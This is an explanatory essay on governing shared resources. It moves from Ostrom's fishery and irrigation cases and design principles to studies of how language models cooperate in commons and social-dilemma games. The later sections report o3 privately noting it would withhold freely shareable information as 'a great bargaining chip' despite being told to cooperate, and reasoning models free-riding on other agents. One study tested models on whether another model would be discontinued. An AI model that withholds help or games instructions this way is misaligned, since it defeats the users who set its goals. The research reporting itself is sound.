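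The rotation shared out the turns but did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited the share jointly, each would get 1/320. But if one of them helped to build a twenty-first net, there would be 168 shares and each son would have a full share. The brothers would nearly double their incomes, while every existing share would lose about 5 per cent of its value.

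A 1933 law was supposed to limit the nets to those already in use, and officials registered 32. Then the price of fish rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. Most fishers wanted a limit, and in 1946 a government official agreed to cap the number at 77. But in the 1960s an entrepreneur persuaded the local member of parliament to help him register more.

The other fishers nearly outwitted him. One family owned shares in both the first net in the rotation and the last of the old nets. When the last old net's turn came, the family launched the first net instead, which restarted the rotation before any of the new nets had a turn. The trick worked twice. In 1966 it led to a fight at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By then the official number of nets was 108, although 20 or 30 would have been enough.

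Ostrom writes: "This was not a problem of ignorance." The fishers knew what the extra nets would do, and they could invent good rules. What they lacked was the power to enforce a limit on people with friends in government. (The loss she describes is the money wasted on unnecessary nets. She does not report that the fish ran out.)

### Eight design principles

Ostrom studied long-lasting commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines to find what they shared. Their rules differed too much from place to place, so she listed eight broader features, which she called design principles.

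| Design principle | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the limits of the resource and who may use it | Outsiders taking what the users have saved |
| Rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more | Rules that don't work in that place, and resentment over unequal burdens |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | Rules that no longer fit the circumstances |
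| Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | Undetected cheating and lazy guards |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences | Bitterness over a single lapse, and habitual cheating |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Quarrels over what a rule means |
| The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Rule-breakers getting officials to overrule the users |
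| Large resources have several levels of organisation | Local rules failing because of what happens elsewhere, such as upstream |

Mawelle's fishers had a rotation that suited their beach and watched each other closely, but they could not keep new nets out or rely on the government to respect their rules. None of the failed commons in Ostrom's book met more than three of the eight principles.

This support is weaker than it seems, because Ostrom chose most of the successful cases because they had lasted, then derived the principles from them. She called the principles speculative and did not claim that a commons needs all of them.

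### How the principles fared later

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list on 91 later studies. These described 77 cases in enough detail for the reviewers to record whether the users had succeeded and which principles they had followed. The reviewers divided three of the principles into two parts each. The results for six features were:

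| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties that start small | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| A government that accepts the users' rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

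The totals vary because many studies did not mention every feature. All the principles were more common among the successes, though the difference for organisation at several levels could be due to chance.

Cox and colleagues found that studies with evidence from actual commons were generally favourable to the principles, while most of the criticism was theoretical. A common objection is that the principles are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, keep their boundaries deliberately vague, sharing overlapping zones and negotiating access as they go. Some critics also think close-knit communities can do without penalties. In a later version of Ostrom's list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, monitors need only be partly accountable to the users.

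It is harder to tell whether the principles cause success. In a study of 95 forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villages hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Good rules could also look more effective than they are, since a village with a thriving forest may find it easier to keep them. And someone who knows that a forest survived may look harder for rules that could explain its survival.

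### Whether the villagers' ability mattered

Neither Ostrom nor Cox and colleagues compared how intelligent the users were, so their evidence supports the view that rules matter without showing that intelligence is unimportant. More intelligent users might be more likely to invent good rules, or might invent them sooner. Ostrom thought that users had found their rules through long trial and error, which better reasoning might shorten.

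Gal Oya, a large irrigation project in Sri Lanka, provides a better comparison because the same farmers changed how they shared water without becoming more intelligent. They had long distrusted each other and the irrigation officials. A research team sent organisers to work with small groups of farmers on practical problems, and only later to help them set up formal organisations. The farmers began to share water in rotation, and over 70 per cent of officials thought that relations with them had improved. Ostrom reports that the gain in harvests more than covered the modest cost. The project also included work on the canals, which may explain part of the gain.

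Expertise from one commons did not carry over to another in California's Mojave Desert, where water users did not yet agree on what the problem was. Users near Los Angeles had ended a race to pump out their groundwater by negotiating limits with the courts' help. The Mojave Water Agency then hired a distinguished lawyer who had worked on two of those settlements. He and the agency treated the whole region as a single basin that was running short. Many users disagreed, and a state report denied that two large parts of it were short of water. A lawsuit over the water ended in 1974 without a settlement, and nobody limited the pumping.

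### Patient fishers and the holes in their nets

Case studies describe whole communities, so they can't show which people in a community limit how much they take. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) studied this among fishers in north-eastern Brazil in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*. The fishers played a public goods game for money and chose between earlier and later rewards. The researchers then compared the results with the mesh size of the fishers' nets and the hole size of their shrimp traps, because smaller openings catch young animals before they have grown or bred, which leaves less for everyone later.

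Fishers who contributed more in the game used gear with larger holes, and so did those who were more willing to wait for a reward. Patience did not predict contributions in the game, where nobody had to wait.

More intelligent fishers might use gear with larger holes because they are more patient, but this effect is probably small. If patience had a correlation of 0.3 with hole size (an invented figure), Shamosh and Gray's correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and patience would imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between intelligence and hole size. The Brazilian result is also only a correlation, and an urgent need for money could lead a fisher to choose both the earlier reward and gear with smaller holes.

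### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

Canada extended its control over coastal waters to 200 miles in the 1970s, which put it in charge of most of the cod off Newfoundland. It was then in much the same position as the sole owner of the lake, and it had professional scientists to estimate the stock. In 1992 the stock collapsed and the government closed the fishery, leaving about 30,000 people out of work.

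The scientists had overestimated the number of fish. *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire, 1996) warns against judging a stock by how much commercial boats catch for a given effort. Suppose half the cod disappear and the rest gather in half the area. A crew that knows where to find them will catch as many per hour as before, so the stock will look healthy. Inshore fishers, who had to wait for the cod to come to them, were complaining about poor catches years before the closure.

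By 1989 the scientists had found much of their error and advised a limit of 125,000 tons. The government set it at 235,000 tons because a much lower limit would have put people out of work immediately. Jeffrey Hutchings, Walters and Richard Haedrich (1997) argued in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that officials had also interfered with how government scientists communicated their findings. Scientists still disagree about how much the unusually cold water contributed to the collapse.

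More able scientists might have noticed the first mistake sooner, but it is less clear that more able ministers would have set a lower catch limit. A sole owner who overfishes bears the later losses, whereas a minister may have left office by then. Ministers also face voters who know they would lose their jobs this year under a lower limit.

Ostrom had criticised Canada's policy two years before the closure, for a different reason. Federal officials treated the whole east coast as open access, although many villages there had their own rules about who could fish where. When the government began to license fishers, people who weren't fishing applied in case it later limited the number of licences. They had foreseen the limit correctly, and their applications made it harder to introduce. Newfoundland had 15,351 registered fishers in 1974 and 35,080 in 1980, while the economist Parzival Copes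 estimated that only about 11,200 people were fishing.

### Comparing countries

If intelligence helps protect shared resources, countries with higher average IQ scores might manage them better. Anastassia Obydenkova, Zafar Nazarov and Raufhon Salahodjaev (2016) reported in *The process of deforestation in weak democracies and the role of intelligence* that, among 185 countries from 1990 to 2010, those with higher estimates of national IQ lost less forest. This link was strongest where democracy was weak.

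National IQ estimates are too poor to support much of a conclusion. In the best-known set, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, only 81 of 185 countries had test results of their own. They estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas (2010) reviewed the studies more systematically and got about 82, partly because they included many that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out. Even the higher figure may not reflect the same ability in places where few children are used to such tests. Rebecca Sear (2022) argues that researchers should not use these datasets at all.

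Better data would not settle what causes what. Wealth pays for forest guards as well as for schools and health care, which raise test scores. Rich countries can preserve their own forests and import timber from poorer countries. Countries that share a climate and history are not independent cases, especially if somebody has copied one country's test score to another.

In *Harnessing the benefits of diversity to address socio-environmental governance challenges*, Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2022) built a model in which a group's success depends on how its members' cognitive abilities and diversity combine with the complexity of the problem. They fitted it to small groups, US states and countries. The idea that ability helps more in some conditions than in others agrees with their laboratory results. But the model could fit both a group of four students and a country for different reasons,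 because countries differ in wealth, laws and history, while students in a laboratory all play under the same rules.

### Restraint among AI companies

The companies developing the most advanced AI employ very able people, and several of their leaders have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. Their situation resembles a shared fishery because a company that releases a powerful system first gets much of the profit, while everyone bears the risk that the system causes a disaster.

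In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Valencia's farmers also made their restraint depend on what others did, but they had guards and a court to assure them that the others were complying.

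In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such assurances in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The other two need agreement from rivals.

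Others deny that a general slowdown is necessary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied as much in September and mentioned Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If companies will delay dangerous models on their own, competition is less of an obstacle than Amodei suggests. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

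These statements are weak evidence of what competition forces companies to do. A company that wants to go faster can blame its rivals, and one that is ahead may benefit from a rule that slows everyone down. A company that opposes such a rule may be trying to catch up.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) analysed this kind of competition in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

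A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *e* is 1 and two teams both know that one is ahead by 0.3. The team behind loses nothing by taking risks, so it would give up all its safety if that let it win. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must therefore lower its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* falls to 0.5, the same leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because its rival would now rather lose to a fairly safe team than win recklessly.

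Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, and that information about capabilities can too. For example, suppose that *e* is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Solving the model for two teams gives these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability, not even its own | 0% |
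| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about how the teams compare has little reason to take risks. If it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, but it becomes slightly less likely to win safely. Once the teams know that they are almost level, a small cut is enough to overtake, so each keeps cutting its safety below the other's until little is left.

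More intelligent teams would probably be better at judging how close their rivals are, which makes them more dangerous in this example. But if capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.5, the three risks are 0, 56 and 42 per cent, so teams that already know their own capability become safer when they learn their rival's.

The teams in this model race once and cannot talk, inspect each other or make binding agreements, much like the players in Ostrom's laboratory who were not allowed to talk. Teams that can make agreements need some information about each other to enforce them. Outside evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals are keeping their safety promises, as the guards did for Valencia's farmers. But the evaluators would also learn how advanced each company's models are, and they might speed up the race if they passed that on.

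## Whether more capable language models cooperate better

The researchers at Warwick could group students by their test scores, but they couldn't raise a student's intelligence and see whether that student then cooperated more. Researchers can come closer to this with AI language models. They can give a weaker and a stronger model the same game in the same words. With some models, they can also turn extra reasoning on or off and change nothing else. And because no memory carries over between runs, they can repeat a game a hundred times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

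The comparison is still imperfect because models from different companies differ in their training as well as their ability. Most experiments also use groups made up of copies of one model, and these copies are more alike than any two people. The results may also not apply to people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that individual models did not adapt their choices as people did, although groups of models reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation in human groups.

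### The GovSim fishery

The five-user lake takes its growth rule from GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a fishery. Each month they choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The agents succeed if the fishery lasts 12 months, but it collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons. In two other versions with the same mathematics, the agents share a pasture or a river that their factories pollute.

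In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim 15 times with each model, five times in each of three versions. GPT-4o succeeded in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other eight models in the main results never succeeded. Some of them, such as Llama-3-8B, took everything in the first month of every run, so each agent got 20 units when it could have had 120 over the year by taking less at a time.

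The models that did best were among the most capable of their time. The researchers also gave each model short problems, such as working out how much a group could take without shrinking the stock, and models that did better on these kept the resource going for longer. Survival time was most closely linked to a test in which a model chose a harvest without a group. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time, although no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. The weaker models therefore seem to have failed largely because they didn't understand the resource. However, most models kept the resource going for only about a month, so the correlations depend heavily on the few that did so for longer, and those models were probably better at many other things too.

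Talking also helped the agents limit overuse, which rose by 22 per cent when the researchers removed discussions for the four most successful models. More than half of the agents' messages were negotiation, and most conversations ended with agreed limits at or below the sustainable level.

In another test, the researchers added a note to each agent's memory that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less of the resource the next month. The note was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" With it, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the amount in the note was the sustainable limit, so the researchers had done the hardest calculation for the agents, and this may have helped them more than the moral question did.

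Even GPT-4o's groups did worse when a selfish agent joined them. The researchers let four agents play for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, though in some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Reasoning models in a single round

Since 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. They are better than earlier models at mathematics and planning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether these models also cooperate more.

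In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps 100 points or contributes them all. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four players. Players who contribute get back only 50 of their own 100 points, but each player ends up with 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games, but in only 33 when it had to work through 15 steps first. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one list ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although the instructions had not told it to earn as much as it could.

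Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it:

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

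Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude row best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares the same model with reasoning off and on. Its cooperation hardly changed. The other rows compare separately named models, which may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

Some reasoning models were also less willing to give up points to punish others. In one game, a player takes points from another, and an onlooker can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less in some games and more in others.

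### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less and still shared in what GPT-4o contributed. But the more o1 agents a group had, the less the group earned. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents.

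GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, and o1 contributed more after playing with GPT-4o, but o1's influence was stronger. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at about 58 per cent and ended below 50.

At Warwick, by contrast, the higher scorers seem to have taught the others to cooperate. One reason may be that the students had a good chance of meeting the same partner again and could learn this from experience. Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, and described future interactions as uncertain. An agent that thinks each round may be the last has little selfish reason to contribute.

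### Rewards and punishments

Longer games with enforcement should give reasoning models more incentive to cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the total among that group's members. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

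If all seven agents are in the same group, each gets back only about 0.23 of every token it contributes. Yet each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. Both figures include a separate 20 tokens that each agent could have spent on rewards and punishments but kept.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round | Chose the group with rewards and punishments |
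|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% |

The four models without special training in reasoning contributed the most. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design (18.3 tokens). People had punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

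The three o3-mini rows complicate the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation. As its reasoning effort increased, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. Punishment probably explains the lower earnings, since each punishment costs the two agents a combined 4 tokens, and punishments became more common relative to rewards as effort increased. In Ostrom's laboratory, the cost of fines also cut into people's earnings when they could fine each other without talking first. The figures for high-effort o3-mini and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

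The agents also gave reasons for their choices. In one case, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", because nobody in its group could punish it. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it wanted to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This argument is mistaken on its own, because each token Llama contributed cost it about 0.77 tokens in that round. But Llama added that others might reward a large contributor, which could make up the loss. o1-mini may have reasoned more accurately about the single round, but its groups earned slightly less than agents would if nobody contributed or punished at all. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

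### Help that costs nothing

Selfishness is a poor explanation when models fail to cooperate even though they have nothing to lose by cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested such a case with ten copies of a model that needed information from each other to complete tasks. Agents could request any piece of information from whoever held it, and the holder could send a copy without losing anything. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the total revenue. Unlike the shared resource in a commons game, the information could not be used up.

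Agents do best by following a simple policy of asking for everything they need, sending whatever others ask for, and submitting each task as soon as it is complete. With this policy, they completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives each model's results as a percentage of that number. In the second column of results, the system made all the requests automatically, so the agents only had to decide whether to send what others asked for. In the third, it answered all requests automatically.

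| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

In the normal game, o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model from the same company. Across all eight models, the correlation between performance and general capability was only 0.16, with capability measured by Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. But eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.6 to 0.8.

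*CLASHarness* (2026), which tests newer models on tasks where agents using a computer come into conflict, also found mixed results. Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 13.8 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 8.3 per cent, fewer than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Passing also requires skill with a computer, so these scores don't measure cooperation alone.

Yadav and colleagues automated parts of the task to test whether models failed because they couldn't do it or because they didn't cooperate. When the system answered requests on o3's behalf, o3 reached 95 per cent of the optimum, so it could evidently request information and submit tasks. When the system made the requests instead, o3 stayed at 15 per cent, so the remaining problem seemed to be that it withheld information.

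The results for o3-mini fit this reading less well. In the normal game, it answered 95 per cent of requests, which suggests it was willing to help. But when the system made the requests, its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent. o3-mini may have been unable to cope with so many requests at once, or may have responded differently to requests that other agents had not chosen to make. Either explanation would mean that the score depends on more than a fixed willingness to help.

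The evidence that o3 held back on purpose is stronger. The researchers examined the private notes that agents wrote before acting, and 39 per cent of o3's mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

When agents received $1,000 for each piece of information they shared, a tenth of the payment for a task, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the optimum. Spelling out the best policy, without the payment for sharing, raised its output by 83 per cent.

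### Reasoning or the developer's training

Li and Shirado suggest that training explains why reasoning models cooperate less. Developers train models with human feedback, which rewards considerate answers. They then train some of these models to reason, using techniques that Li and Shirado trace partly to programs for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Li and Shirado acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, and it does not account for why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation hardly fell.

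*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, usually played over ten rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, and its thinking version 26.5 per cent.

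Some companies' larger models cooperated more than their smaller ones. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its four most capable models about 70 per cent. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models.

Newer models did not consistently cooperate more. Cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent between versions 2.0 and 3. Affonso also reports that cooperation in OpenAI's models fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the even smaller GPT-5 Nano, so size may partly explain the fall.

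In Affonso's tests, models of similar ability from different companies behaved alike on coordination and strategic depth, but not on cooperation. Cooperation therefore seems to depend heavily on developers' choices in training, not just on capability, and a company could make a very capable model either generous or selfish.

### The wording of the game

The same model can also cooperate in one experiment and defect in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's repeated games, it cooperated at most 18.5 per cent of the time in any round, including the first. Repetition should make cooperation more attractive, so the difference probably comes from how the experimenters described the choice. Li and Shirado asked whether the model wanted to give points to a partner. Affonso's prompt offered two lettered options and a list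 of payoffs, which looks more like a textbook exercise with a correct answer.

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) changed only how GovSim's instructions described the agents' relations with each other. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In groups of three, agents managed the resource clearly better with positive descriptions than with negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even calling the relations neutral had a different effect from not mentioning them.

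Models may therefore read some prompts as games to win. This would explain why o3 bargained over information it could share without losing anything, and why it shared more once the instructions spelled out what to do. It would also mean that a low score in such a game is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real fishery, where nobody presents a table of payoffs. But developers can't count on users to choose their words carefully, so this sensitivity to wording is a danger when a model manages a shared resource.

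### Strategic insight or habit

Reasoning models might also defect because they understand that defecting earns more in a single round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that every model it tested except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. On the CoopEval benchmark, recent models of all kinds also defected in one-shot games.

But most of these models started to cooperate when the researchers told them how similar the other player was. Six went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. This is close to Hofstadter's argument for cooperating with an identical reasoner. More reasoning brought the models' choices closer to the paper's formal theory, so in this setting it helped them find a reason to cooperate.

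Gemini 3 Pro's play in Affonso's experiment also looks strategic. It cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth, then never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. It may have cooperated for cooperation's own sake, or because it didn't account for the game ending.

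*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five models with a game designed to tell strategy from habit: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a disaster may destroy everyone's savings.

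Players who contribute an equal share of the target keep 20 units. Players who contribute nothing keep an average of 4 units when the risk of disaster is 90 per cent and 36 when it is 10 per cent, so at the lower risk, contributing enough to avert the disaster makes the whole group poorer. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even when there was no risk. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which choice would earn more, but their contributions barely changed.

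The researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. Most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, as a good strategist would. The other models' cooperation had looked wise only because cooperating is the right choice in most games of this kind. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, and the researchers used non-reasoning versions of Qwen and Grok, so stronger models may adapt better.

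Evidence on some of the latest models is mixed. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, partly by giving them a say in whether another model would be discontinued. GLM 5.3 acted to prevent this about as often whether or not its actions were public, which suggests steady concern for others more than interest in its reputation. But it gave models unlike itself more credits and better tasks when its actions were public, so it also responded to incentives.

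More reasoning can also help a group survive. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the GovSim fishery in which agents pass laws and drop out if they run short of fish. When the lake could not feed all five agents, turning on extended thinking raised the number of runs without starvation from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40. In all eleven, the agents had removed members from the group, which shows foresight but is not what most people would call cooperation.

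People's choices about which models to use will also affect which ones manage shared resources. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents copied the strategies of higher earners. In a population of only six, the model that contributed least became more common because it always earned more than the others in its group, and the group then met its target less often. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high. Low contributors still earned more than their partners, but they more often ended up together in groups that missed the target.

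## AI populations under scarcity and under contracts

The same AI model can preserve a shared resource under some conditions and exhaust it under others. Several experiments from 2026 test this by using the same models and varying how scarce the resource is or what agreements the agents can make.

### A reserve that refills too slowly

In the simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of a model each manage the electricity of one user, who generates power by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. Each user has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the four are 11 kWh short in total every night. They can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and, like many fish stocks, refills fastest when it is half full. They can also switch off some appliances, add power to the reserve, or fall back on the public grid.

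The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going, and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone. The agents could not talk or see what the others had taken. Only the speed at which the reserve refilled varied. The table shows how far the reserve was below its fastest-refilling level, on average over 24 rounds:

| Most the reserve can regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
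|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could regain the 11 kWh they needed, and overdrew it when it couldn't. When the reserve recharged most slowly, the agents nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The same agents later ran short as a result, and more than 90 per cent of the power they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

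A small sacrifice would have prevented this. In the slowest condition, the agents needed 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could regain. If each had switched off about 0.46 kWh of appliances a night, less than 5 per cent of its use, the reserve would have stayed about half full, apart from some wear. If they had taken the full 11 kWh every night, it would have run out in about ten rounds. It lasted between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so the agents probably held back or contributed a little, but not enough to sustain the reserve.

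### Impatience, or a game that might end

The researchers also calculated what selfish agents would do if they planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, such agents would have kept the reserve at its best level in all four conditions. With a discount factor of 0.90, they would have let it fall 36 per cent below that level in the milder scarcity and 58 per cent below it in the worse one, which is almost exactly what Grok did.

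Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, because a selfish agent that cared enough about its own later supply would have held back. The models behaved more like impatient agents than shrewd ones. Better planning could have helped them even if it didn't make them more generous, which supports the modest version of the safeguard claim.

But an agent can look impatient for other reasons. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate. The agents also didn't know how many rounds there would be. A 10 per cent chance that each round was the last would work like a discount factor of 0.90, and by the researchers' calculation, selfish agents would then be right to drain the reserve. The calculation is approximate because it considers only strategies that use constant fractions, such as always requesting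 half of what one needs, and accepts a solution if no agent could gain more than about 5 per cent by switching strategies.

Raising the reasoning effort in the slowest condition cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but did not help GPT or Grok.

### A claim about sophistication

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes a broader claim about scarcity. In its experiment, seven agents each decide in every round whether to try to use a resource that has room for only some of them, as when seven electric cars share two charging points. If too many try, the system overloads. An agent gains a point if it tries when there is room or stays away when there isn't, and otherwise loses one.

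Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. The simplest population made independent random choices. The most sophisticated ones combined different language models, learned from their results and formed groups with similar habits. The most sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when the resource had room for less than about half of the agents, and less often when it had room for more. He concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give all the cars the same cheap software.

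The models were tiny, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their only task was to predict the next number in a list of recent attendance figures. Johnson replies that small devices will run models like these. The results are therefore relevant to such devices, but they provide little evidence about intelligence in general.

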